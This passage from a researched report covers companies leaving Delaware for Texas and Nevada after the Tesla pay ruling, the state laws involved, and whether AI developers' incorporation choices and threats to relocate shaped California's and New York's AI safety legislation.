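The second pay vote didn't restore the pay plan either, at least at first. In December 2024 McCormick refused to reverse her ruling, partly because Tesla had created the new evidence after losing the trial, and partly because she found the second proxy statement misleading too. She also awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million, which was 15% of the $2.3 billion she used as the value of cancelling the plan.

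The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) restored the plan that December. Cancelling a deal is a proper remedy only if the court can put both sides back where they started. The justices held that this was impossible because Musk had already done six years of work, and that the gains on shares he already owned did not compensate him for it. They also held that McCormick had been wrong to expect the directors to propose a smaller remedy.

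Tornetta won $1 in damages. His lawyers' award fell to about $55 million (Egan, 2026, *The Rise of ‘DExit’*). The court based the new award on four times their ordinary hourly charges (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*).

The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done anything wrong, and chose not to decide the question. The case therefore leaves unclear whether a Delaware court would treat a founder with a fifth of the votes as a controlling shareholder. When the justices ruled, Tesla had been a Texas corporation for eighteen months.

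### How a company moves

A lawsuit made public the board papers of TripAdvisor, the travel website, and they show how the process works. Its directors first discussed leaving Delaware for Nevada in November 2022. Managers presented the advantages, including better protection for directors and officers, business courts and lower fees. In February they warned that Nevada's judges might have less experience of corporate law and that some investors might think the state less friendly to shareholders. The board approved the move on March 23, 2023.

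A company then sends shareholders a proxy statement with the terms and the board's reasons. In its statement, TripAdvisor told shareholders that the move would end directors' liability for breaches of loyalty short of fraud or other deliberate wrongdoing. Managers had told the board the same thing in private, which supports the company's public reasons. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison.

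Since 2022, converting a Delaware corporation has required approval by a majority of all its voting power, instead of the unanimous vote required before. A shareholder who doesn't vote in effect votes no. If a company has 100 million votes and holders of 70 million take part, the board needs just over 50 million, or about 71% of the votes cast. This can be difficult for a company with many small shareholders. Forward Industries, a small New York company, failed in August 2025 to get the majority of outstanding shares it needed to move to Nevada.

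A company with a controlling shareholder may be able to skip a shareholder meeting. If state law and the company's bylaws allow it, shareholders with enough votes can approve the move by signing a written consent. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, left Delaware for Texas this way. Holders of about 78% of its voting power signed, according to Foley, and the conversion took effect on December 15, 2025.

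After approval, the company files conversion documents with the secretary of state in each state. It stays the same company, so it doesn't have to transfer its assets. Egan also describes the older method, in which the company sets up a subsidiary in the new state and merges into it, usually exchanging shares one for one.

After a company reincorporates, shareholders own the same stakes and employees report to the same managers. The new state's law now governs the company's internal affairs, and the charter may require shareholders to bring internal disputes in the new state's courts. The company also stops accruing Delaware franchise tax. Delaware law still applies to shareholder suits over what directors did before the move, as Tesla acknowledged.

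For a public company, the main expenses are lawyers and the proxy statement, and the main risk is losing the shareholder vote. Foley also warns that plaintiffs' lawyers have started to examine these proxy statements for inadequate explanations, so even a company leaving to avoid lawsuits may first have to defend one over its proxy statement.

### How courts review the decision

TripAdvisor spent almost two years defending a shareholder suit over its plan to move to Nevada. Its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, proposed the same move. The parent held about 21% of TripAdvisor's economic value but 56% of its votes, and Gregory Maffei held 43% of the votes in the parent. Both proposals passed in June 2023 because of Maffei's control. Assuming he and the parent voted all their shares in favor, only 5.4% of TripAdvisor's other shares and 30.4% of the parent's other shares supported the plan. The companies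 agreed not to convert while the suit was pending.

The shareholders argued that Maffei and the directors were giving themselves a lower risk of having to pay damages, a benefit nobody else would receive. The Court of Chancery agreed that this could be a conflict of interest and refused to dismiss the case. It compared the directors to an insurer that tightens a policy's conditions without cutting the premium, and so gains at once, even if no customer has yet had an accident. The judge wrote that Delaware law would be "piteously naive" if it ignored this immediate gain.

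In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon*. It applied the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on proper information and in the company's interest, and does not second-guess them. The plaintiffs had identified no past misconduct, threatened lawsuit or planned deal where the move would protect Maffei, so the court thought the benefit to him was too speculative to count.

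The justices distinguished earlier cases in which insiders had tried to get rid of existing claims. In one, a controller accused of disloyalty had adopted a clause that excused both his past and future conduct. A board that reincorporates to end a pending lawsuit would still have to prove the move was fair. Lawyers say a board should act on a "clear day", before trouble starts.

The lower court's insurance comparison makes economic sense. Legal protection is valuable before anyone needs it, which is why companies buy liability insurance for their directors. But the Supreme Court's rule is easier to apply, and the alternative would have made it hard for any company with a controlling shareholder to leave Delaware without a trial. After the ruling, a controller who plans ahead can move a company to Nevada even if nearly all the other shareholders object.

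### What Texas and Nevada offer

Nevada law mainly limits what directors have to pay if they lose a lawsuit. The standard in TripAdvisor's proxy statement is the state's general rule, though a company can use its charter to make directors liable for more. Managers also told TripAdvisor's board that Nevada courts would apply the state's own business judgment rule, rather than entire fairness, even to a deal with a controlling shareholder. Directors selling a Nevada company also don't have the duty they would have in Delaware to get the best price reasonably available. Nevada told the Delaware Supreme Court that most self-dealing is intentional, so directors of Nevada companies could still be liable for it. But a shareholder has to prove intent, which is usually the hardest part.

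Texas does more to limit who can sue. Its Business Court began hearing cases in September 2024. The governor appoints the judges, who need at least ten years of relevant experience. A company can require shareholders to bring internal disputes there and to give up a jury trial.

In 2025 the Texas legislature wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and for others that opt in. According to *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026), a shareholder in Texas can overcome the rule's presumption in favor of management only by showing fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act outside the company's legal powers. A Delaware judge, by contrast, can decide that a particular deal calls for stricter review.

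Suppose a company pays $500 million for a start-up that belongs to its controlling shareholder, without asking independent directors or the other shareholders to approve, and the start-up turns out to be worthless. If a shareholder sued in Delaware, the defendants would probably have to prove that the price and the process were fair, while in Texas the shareholder would have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing. The law firm Vinson & Elkins says in its guide to these moves, *Lone Star Ambitions*, that Texas courts are unlikely to apply Delaware's fairness test at all.

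A shareholder of a Texas company must also ask the board to act before bringing a derivative suit. In Delaware, a shareholder can skip this step by showing that asking would be futile. If the Texas company's independent directors refuse, their decision binds the court. The company can also ask a judge to confirm in advance that a committee is independent, which makes the committee hard to challenge later.

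Texas companies can then require shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit, and Tesla adopted the maximum, 3%. That stake is worth about $41.9 billion at the market value Sautter and Baheti use, $1.398 trillion. The median American family that owns stocks directly has about $15,000 worth, so it would take some 2.8 million such families, with all of those holdings in Tesla, to bring one suit. Tornetta's case was a derivative suit, so a shareholder bringing a similar one against Tesla today would have to meet the 3% threshold, alone or with others.

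Defenders of the 3% threshold say shareholders can pool their shares to meet it. Sautter and Baheti reply that small investors have no practical way to find one another, because brokers hold most of their shares and any list of shareholders has to come through the company. A Texas company can also refuse to open its records to a shareholder who expects to sue it. The biggest fund managers could meet the threshold at many companies without help, but they may not want to sue.

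A second Texas law, in force since September 2025, lets a company accept shareholder proposals only from holders of at least 3% of the voting shares or $1 million worth, whichever is less. They must have owned the shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The option is open to listed companies with their principal office in Texas or a listing on a Texas exchange, and it doesn't apply to director elections, as ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race* notes. At Tesla, the $1 million minimum would apply. Many wealthy individuals could meet it, but soliciting the holders of two-thirds of the votes in a trillion-dollar company would be much harder.

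These restrictions may soon matter more because the federal Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in September 2026 to repeal its rule on shareholder proposals. Repeal would leave states and companies to set the rules.

Companies don't have to adopt either threshold, and those without a controlling shareholder have been cautious. Exxon Mobil proposed in 2026 to reincorporate in Texas after 144 years in New Jersey. It turned down the 3% rule for lawsuits and, for the time being, the limit on proposals. ArcBest, a freight company, declined both and wrote its refusal of the proposal limit into its charter. Dillard's, a department store chain with a controlling shareholder, asked for both when it moved in 2025. Southern Methodist University's Reincorporation Tracker listed only seven companies with the lawsuit threshold at the end of April 2026, one of them still under review.

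### Fees and stated reasons

TripAdvisor paid about $250,725 in Delaware franchise tax for 2022. In Nevada it expected to pay $1,725, made up of $500 for a business licence and $1,225 to file its list of directors and officers. Jetley and Mulford of the consultancy Analysis Group take these figures from the company's proxy statement. The saving of $249,000 a year is small for a listed company, and the reduced fee award in the Tesla case was about 220 times as large.

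In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt counted the reasons companies gave shareholders in 2025 for reincorporating. They work for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. A company could give several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The proxy season is when most American companies hold their annual meetings.

| Reason stated | 2025 proxy season | July to December 2025 |
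|---|---|---|
| Legal environment of a state | 59% | 81% |
| Delaware's franchise tax and fees | 45% | 50% |
| Litigation risk | 38% | 38% |
| Business operations | 24% | 25% |
| Liability of directors and officers | 34% | 19% |

The second column covers only 16 companies, so 81% means 13 of them. Ten of the 16 were leaving Delaware, and two wanted to move there. Probably eight of the ten that were leaving mentioned the tax, since a company that was staying or arriving would have little reason to complain about Delaware's fees.

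Nolledo and colleagues suggest that companies had started to care more about state corporate law as a whole than about particular lawsuits against directors. That may be true, or companies may only have changed their wording. "We prefer the legal environment in Nevada" and "our directors are less likely to have to pay damages in Nevada" can describe the same motive, and the first is easier to present to shareholders.

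In their proxy statements, companies mostly cite lawsuits and predictability. The advertising company Trade Desk complained that Delaware had no clear statutory test for who controls a company, and said this encouraged law firms to try new legal theories. Dropbox expected Nevada's reliance on statutes to be more predictable than Delaware's reliance on judges. Dillard's said that suits by lawyers working for a share of the winnings had raised the price of insurance for directors. Liberty TripAdvisor's managers told the board that companies in Maffei's group had faced at least eight shareholder suits in Delaware since 2012.

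These complaints have some basis. Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* describes a rise in both shareholder lawsuits against Delaware companies and the fees that plaintiffs' lawyers receive. But a lawsuit that a board finds expensive and distracting may still have merit; Tornetta, for example, persuaded a judge after a five-day trial.

A few companies reincorporate in a state because they already operate there. Tesla had its headquarters in Austin, and Exxon's senior executives have worked in Texas for 35 years. None of the common reasons for reincorporating concerns AI rules or any other regulation of what a company sells, and reincorporating doesn't change those rules.

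### A race to the bottom or to the top

Legal scholars have argued for half a century about whether this competition between states is good for investors. In 1974, William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that it was bad for them. He said that managers choose where a company incorporates and states want the tax revenue, so states compete by giving managers what they want, and shareholders lose protection each time. Cary called this a race to the bottom, said Delaware was winning it, and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

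Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked share prices. If Delaware's law let managers take money from shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise capital and would be easier to take over, and their managers could lose their jobs. Managers therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors like. Roberta Romano, also at Yale, added evidence in the 1980s that share prices tended to rise when companies announced that they would reincorporate, usually in Delaware. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on franchise tax reassures companies, because it gives the state a strong reason to keep its law up to date.

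Companies could leave Delaware under either theory, so telling the two apart depends on whether shareholders gain or lose. *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, part of the Reincorporation Tracker, compares the share prices of companies that moved with the prices predicted from the overall market. It found no clear effect, either when companies announced the plan (p = 0.60) or when the outcome was known (p = 0.82). If moving had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 60% and 82% of the time, respectively.

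With so few companies to study, though, a modest gain or loss could easily go unnoticed. The results are also fragile. For example, the researchers first linked a 37% one-day fall in Sonoma Pharmaceuticals' share price to its plan to reincorporate, then discovered that the company had announced a cheap share offering that day.

In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, a law that gave directors and controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest public companies incorporated in other states. Delaware companies' shares fell by about 1.4% relative to the others when the state announced the bill. The losses were greatest at companies with large shareholders or with a special class of shares that carries extra votes, where outside investors have the most to fear from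 insiders.

Cary would have expected that result. Delaware was under pressure from Texas and Nevada, it made its law more favorable to insiders, and investors marked down the companies where insiders had the most power. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) reports another study, in which Delaware companies and others performed similarly between the bill's introduction in February and its signing in late March. The two findings may be compatible, since five weeks of other news can obscure a 1.4% fall around one announcement. The shorter comparison is the better test of how investors reacted to the bill, though it can't show whether they were right.

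Companies' moves suggest that Cary and Winter were describing different kinds of company. Exxon had to persuade many scattered shareholders, and it gave up the Texas rules they were most likely to resent, much as Winter would have predicted. Maffei, by contrast, already had the votes. A low share price costs a controlling shareholder money but doesn't expose him to a takeover, and he may think better legal protection is worth that loss.

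Chekroun (2026), a professor of business law at ESCP Business School, forecasts a similar split, with Delaware keeping most ordinary public companies and Nevada and Texas attracting those with a controlling shareholder. If he is right, founders who control their companies will find it easiest to leave Delaware and have the most to gain from leaving.

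## How many companies have left Delaware, and are AI developers among them?

About 1% of large listed American companies have left Delaware since the start of 2024. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is the only leading AI developer known to have left since then, and it left two years before it bought xAI.

### The count since 2024

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies that left Delaware between January 1, 2024 and July 1, 2026, mostly for Nevada or Texas. Five others moved to Delaware. Analysis Group puts the net loss at 27, although 33 departures minus five arrivals is 28. In 2022 and 2023, before the Tesla pay ruling, Delaware gained four more companies than it lost.

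Jetley and Mulford, who produce the count, search securities filings for phrases such as "plan of conversion". They include companies worth at least $250 million when they moved. They exclude pending moves, mergers done for a purpose other than moving, and SPACs (shell companies that list on an exchange to buy a private business).

At the end of June 2026, 3,579 companies of that size had their headquarters in the United States and traded on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. The 33 departures equal 0.9% of them. The rate among Delaware companies is higher, because many of the 3,579 were never incorporated in Delaware. If Delaware's two-thirds share of the Fortune 500 also holds for smaller companies, about 2,400 of the 3,579 were Delaware companies, and 1.4% of those left in two and a half years. If Delaware's share is 60%, the rate is 1.5%.

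Companies have been leaving Delaware faster. Of the 33 that left, 12 did so in the first half of 2026, compared with 21 in the previous two years combined. The most common destination may also have shifted from Nevada to Texas. In the first half of 2025, ISS found 18 companies proposing to leave Delaware, 12 of them for Nevada and one for Texas. In the first half of 2026, seven of the 12 companies that left went to Texas.

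Counts that include small companies and unfinished moves are larger. LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) lists 43 moves announced between the start of 2026 and early July, including 32 out of Delaware and five into it. Four of the 32 were related Texas energy businesses, together worth $89 billion, that announced their moves at the same time. None is a corporation, so a count of corporations would exclude them.

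*The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reported 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by mid-2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. The lawyers Anderson interviewed still saw no mass exodus. One said many of her clients did not "feel a strong need to reincorporate right now". Benjamin Edwards, a law professor in Nevada, expected more companies to move later in 2026, especially founder-controlled companies.

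Of the 16 companies on LexBlog's list that planned to reincorporate from Delaware to Texas, 11 already had their main executive office in Texas. None of the 13 going from Delaware to Nevada had its main office in Nevada. Only two of the 43 companies on the list, Samsara and Archer Aviation, had their main office in California. Samsara sells software for managing vehicle fleets and Archer is developing electric aircraft; neither trains frontier AI models.

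### Companies, dollars and new listings

The losses look much bigger by market value. Nine of the ten largest companies to reincorporate since 2024 left Delaware (the tenth, Exxon Mobil, left New Jersey). They were worth about $1.16 trillion when they moved, and Tesla accounted for half of that. Dell made up nearly three-quarters of the value that left in the first half of 2026.

A company's market value is a poor guide to how much Delaware loses when it leaves, because the state caps its annual franchise tax at about $250,000 even for the largest companies. Tesla's departure therefore cost the state about as much tax as TripAdvisor's. If all 33 companies had paid the maximum, Delaware would be losing a little over $8 million a year. The greater risk to the state is that lawyers will stop recommending it to new companies by default.

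Delaware corporations accounted for more than 80% of initial public offerings by companies worth over $250 million from 2022 to 2024. Their share fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. Measured by value, their share in early 2026 was only 7%. The difference is almost entirely due to SpaceX, which listed as a Texas corporation at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Four of the five largest companies to list in that period were incorporated in Delaware, including the AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems.

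Delaware's share for 2025 depends on which companies are in the sample. *DExit: Evidence from 2025 IPOs* (Jenkins 2026) reports data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware's share at just under 62%, Nevada's at nearly 17% and Texas's at just under 4%. The bank may have included smaller companies, which are more likely to care about Nevada's low fees. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, for example, told shareholders that it paid Delaware about $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650.

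Delaware is also still attracting new businesses that aren't listed on any exchange. UCLA law professor Andrew Verstein found a "sharp increase" in Delaware incorporations in 2025, in absolute terms and relative to other states, according to *More on "DExit"* (2026), a post on a corporate law blog.

### Votes with and without a controlling shareholder

A founder with most of the votes can reincorporate a company outside Delaware if the board agrees. Other companies have to persuade their shareholders, and several have won the vote only narrowly.

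| Company and destination | Largest voting holders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dell, Texas, 2026 | Michael Dell, 78% | Approved with 94% or 97% |
| Samsara, Nevada, 2026 | Sanjit Biswas and John Bicket, 77% | Written consent, no meeting |
| Coinbase, Texas, 2025 | Brian Armstrong, 49% | Written consent, no meeting |
| Datadog, Nevada, 2026 | Olivier Pomel and Alexis Lê-Quôc, 30% | Approved with 57% |
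| FirstCash, Texas, 2026 | BlackRock, 11% | Approved with 54% |
| Simon Property Group, Indiana, 2025 | Vanguard, 14% | Approved with 53% |
| Archer Aviation, Texas, 2026 | Probably many small investors | Failed with 31% |

Analysis Group gives both figures for Dell, and *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) reports the higher one. The lower figure may be a share of all eligible votes, and the higher a share of the votes cast. Michael Dell had enough votes to approve the move alone. If he voted all his shares in favor, and if this explanation of the two figures is right, about 73% of the remaining voting power also backed the move.

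At Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, the move would have failed without the two founders' votes. Assuming that they voted for it and that the 57% is a share of all votes, only about 39% of the other voting power supported it. That calculation counts shareholders who did not vote as opposed, so it doesn't show that most outside investors disliked the plan.

Archer's proposal to leave Delaware failed on June 26, 2026, the day Dell's move took effect. Shareholders cast 234.1 million votes for it and 44.5 million against, or about 84% in favor. But investors holding another 201.8 million shares through brokers gave no instructions, and brokers may not vote on such a proposal without them. Archer needed a majority of all eligible votes and got 31%. On those figures, it was about 146 million votes short and could have won only if nearly three-quarters of the uninstructed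 shares had voted yes.

A company with a controlling shareholder can leave Delaware more easily, but companies without one leave too. In six of the twelve departures in early 2026, one person or firm held more than a third of the votes, which is roughly the level at which a shareholder can count as controlling under Delaware's 2025 law. Nolledo and colleagues found significant or controlling shareholders behind 55% of reincorporation proposals in the spring of 2025, but only 29% in the second half of that year. Four proposals failed in the second half, all for moves to Nevada.

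The big fund managers have helped companies without a controlling shareholder reincorporate. BlackRock backed eleven of the twelve proposals to move to Texas that came to a vote between April and June 2026, according to *Reincorporations* (Dunshee, 2026). State Street and one of Vanguard's largest funds also supported two of the biggest moves, against the advice of the proxy adviser ISS. BlackRock has some interest in Texas's success because it owns a stake in the new Texas Stock Exchange, but that doesn't explain how State Street and the Vanguard fund voted.

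### How share prices reacted

The share-price study in the Reincorporation Tracker found no clear effect from moving. Share prices differed from the predicted price by an average of −0.22% across 47 companies on the day they announced their plans, and by +0.16% across 31 companies on the day of the result.

A change in a company's governance typically moves its share price by 0.2% to 0.5%, but this test can reliably detect only average effects of about 1.1% or more. It could therefore miss an average loss of 1%, which for Dell would be $2.6 billion.

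The study is also provisional. Many of the announcement dates had not yet been checked against the original filings, and correcting some of them had already turned several apparent gains into losses, or losses into gains. The separate averages for Texas (−1.11% across 19 companies) and Nevada (−1.66% across 25) can't be right if the overall average is, because the other three companies would have had to rise by about 17% each. The Texas and Nevada figures may be left over from an earlier version of the data. It would be unwise to cite this study as evidence that either state's law is good or bad for investors.

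### Where the AI developers have their charters

Most leading AI developers are Delaware companies, wherever they have their offices.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Headquarters | Control of shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | Nonprofit appoints the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | Founders, 50.1% of general votes once it lists |
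| Alphabet (Google) | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a majority |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Mark Zuckerberg, a majority |
| Amazon | Delaware | Seattle | No controlling shareholder |
| Microsoft | Washington | Redmond, Washington | No controlling shareholder |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Starbase, Texas | Elon Musk, about 82% |

OpenAI chose Delaware again when it restructured. In October 2025 the state's governor, Matt Meyer, welcomed the new public benefit corporation as "a cutting-edge Delaware entity" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI could conveniently have tried another state because it had to create a new company anyway, but Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the deal, and choosing Nevada would have been unlikely to help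 win her approval.

Anthropic was still incorporated in Delaware a year later. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

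Anthropic's voting structure would give its founders considerable influence over any future move. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If a conversion counts as a general matter, the founders could approve one without any other shareholder. They would also need the board's approval, and the independent trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, will generally have the power to elect a majority of the board. Founders of ordinary controlled companies seldom face such a check.

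Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are, or soon will be, the kind of founder-controlled company that Chekroun expects to leave Delaware. None is known to have left so far. Founders with enough votes to leave may see no reason to do so, especially now that Delaware has changed its law in their favor.

### Nevada, Texas and xAI

xAI never had a Delaware charter to give up. Musk set it up as a Nevada company in 2023. It bought X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI's holding company the following February, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records. SpaceX had been a Delaware corporation until February 2024, when Musk moved it to Texas about two weeks after losing the Tesla pay case.

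xAI's investors therefore went from owning shares in a Nevada company to owning shares in a Texas one. Their position depends on Musk under either state's law. He holds about 82% of SpaceX's votes, and his special shares let him choose a majority of the board on their own. If SpaceX adopted the maximum Texas threshold for derivative suits, shareholders would need a stake of about $53 billion, at its listing valuation, to bring one.

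The merger did not take xAI outside SB 53, because the laboratory was still in Palo Alto and offered Grok to Californians. It may not have changed whether xAI counts as a large developer either, since the revenue test includes affiliates and SpaceX describes the two companies as having been under common control before the merger. The statute may define control differently from accounting rules, but Musk led both companies, and his voting power would have been strong evidence of control.

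### Andreessen Horowitz and Meta

In July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it was leaving Delaware and urged other companies to consider doing the same. It moved AH Capital Management, which Mayer Brown (2026) identifies as the firm's primary business, to Nevada. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but doesn't train frontier models, so this wasn't a case of an AI developer leaving Delaware.

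Jaikumar Ramaswamy, who had warned of departures over SB 1047 a year earlier, co-wrote the announcement with two others. This time he was writing about his own firm, and he complained about judges. As Hoggatt and colleagues summarize its reasons, the firm thought the Court of Chancery had become more subjective, Delaware lawsuits were slow and expensive, directors faced too much personal risk, and Nevada's rules were clearer. None of these reasons concerns AI safety law.

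Coinbase left for Texas four months later, and Tempus AI is among the companies that have moved to Nevada. Tempus is a healthcare business that analyses medical data, and doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable AI models.

Meta is the developer whose departure would have mattered most. It was reportedly considering leaving Delaware in 2025, probably for Texas, but had not left by early July 2026. It does not appear in Analysis Group's ranking of the largest moves since 2024, where its value of more than $1 trillion would have put it first, or in LexBlog's list of planned moves announced in 2026. Zuckerberg could probably have won a shareholder vote by himself, so opposition from other shareholders is unlikely to have stopped him.

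### What a new charter changes for AI safety

Where an AI developer is incorporated can affect safety through the duties of its directors, although none of these moves changed the AI safety statutes that a developer has to obey. Delaware courts allow shareholders to sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let such a case go ahead against the directors of an ice cream company after its contaminated products killed three people. A shareholder could try the same argument against an AI developer's directors if they never asked about dangerous models. These suits are hard to win in Delaware because the shareholder has to show bad faith. They would probably be harder to win in Nevada or Texas, which have stricter requirements for holding directors liable.

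As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a duty to its public purpose. A shareholder who thinks the board has neglected that purpose can sue under Delaware law only with at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by Anthropic's models can't sue this way unless they own enough stock. If Anthropic reincorporated in another state, that state's law would determine who could sue and what they had to prove.

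OpenAI is the clearest case of a state of incorporation affecting how a developer handles safety, because its Delaware charter gave that state's attorney general a say over its restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the terms she obtained require the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

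These terms go beyond what SB 53 requires, but they bind only OpenAI, and California obtained many of the same terms without relying on the company's charter. No charity controls Meta, Google or SpaceX, and their states of incorporation have no comparable power over how they release models.

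## Did the warnings change the laws?

Delaware changed its law to keep companies. It passed SB 21 less than two months after the press reported that Meta might leave, and one of the bill's sponsors told her colleagues that the aim was for companies to stay. California softened its AI bills after opponents predicted that companies would leave, but Newsom and Wiener did not give relocation as a reason in their official explanations, and the industry had raised many other objections.

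If a law was weakened after a company warned that it might leave, that doesn't prove the warning was the cause. Better evidence would be an official admitting the motive, a record of officials meeting with the company, or an amendment that addresses the warning and no other complaint.

### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener announced amendments to SB 1047 on August 15, 2024, eight days after Lofgren wrote to him about companies incorporating elsewhere. OpenAI's letter, which predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, came six days after the amendments, so it can't have caused them. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives reasons for the changes. At the time, Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

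| Amendment | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Developers no longer certify their safety work under penalty of perjury | To create no new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties apply only to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Concern about premature enforcement |
| The state does not create a new agency, the Frontier Model Division | Concern about overhead |
| Developers must take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" | Models can behave unexpectedly |
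| Spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning never makes someone a developer | Protection for open-source work |
| Developers record specific tests before release, not before training | Developers can't always plan tests in advance |
| Developers and cloud providers need not set uniform prices | Feedback about unintended effects |

Only the perjury amendment matches a specific warning of departure. Chamber of Progress had said the perjury clause would make developers flee, and Midha had said no rational founder would risk jail. But Anthropic had asked for the same change in July without suggesting it might leave. It had also asked Wiener to drop the new agency, and Fortune (2024) describes the company as "heavily involved" in shaping the final bill. Anthropic's requests match the amendments better than any of the warnings do.

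Wiener said he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for the open-source community, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). He also toughened parts of the bill, with changes that would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports and subjected auditors to binding rules and penalties for lying.

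None of the amendments tied the bill's coverage to a developer's location or to doing business in California. Ramaswamy thought that without such a provision, developers could avoid the bill by moving. Wiener could have added one in August if he had been worried about companies moving, but he evidently thought the bill would reach them anyway.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom did not mention companies leaving California. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but said he took seriously the responsibility to regulate them. He rejected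 the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

Read literally, Newsom's main objection was a reason to cover more developers, including small ones, which would be an odd response to fears that start-ups would leave the state in large numbers. In a reply that the California Senate published, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

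Fear of losing the industry was probably still part of Newsom's thinking. He had said in May that he didn't want to cede AI to other states, and he warned in the veto message against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But a governor can worry about innovation without expecting anyone to move, since a laboratory may build less even if it stays in San Francisco. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, blamed the influence of "the deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but the industry can influence a governor by lobbying, without threatening to leave.

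### From the expert group to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Li had criticized SB 1047 that summer, though her objections were about its effects on universities, small companies and open models.

In its June 2025 report, the group favored transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which became the core of SB 53. Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The experts' advice and the veto of SB 1047 explain the narrower bill well enough without assuming that fear of companies leaving played a part.

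Legislators weakened SB 53 further before they passed it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed third-party audits. One amendment required developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft caused death or injury.

Technology lobbyists had told Wiener that they disliked the earlier versions, but it isn't known who asked for which change. Wiener did not answer the Public Press's request for records, and legislative officials declined to release them. In 2025, trade groups had said little about companies leaving, so the industry seems to have won these concessions mainly with other arguments. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving, but because of the charity investigation.

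New York made similar concessions, although none of the leading AI developers has its headquarters there. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that legislators revise it. The amendments they introduced in January copied large parts of SB 53, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a ban on releasing potentially unsafe models.

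Industry groups had run advertisements and sent text messages against the act, and their allies had raised money for Hochul's re-election. Andrew Gounardes, who co-wrote the act, told the Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. Some of the messages warned of job losses, and New York wants more technology jobs. But no frontier laboratory had its headquarters in New York, so the industry's success there suggests that California might have made much the same concessions even if no one had warned that companies would leave.

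### The children's chatbot bill

In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times linked another veto, of AB 1064, to companies' threats to leave (*State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit*, 2025). The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and having sexually explicit conversations.

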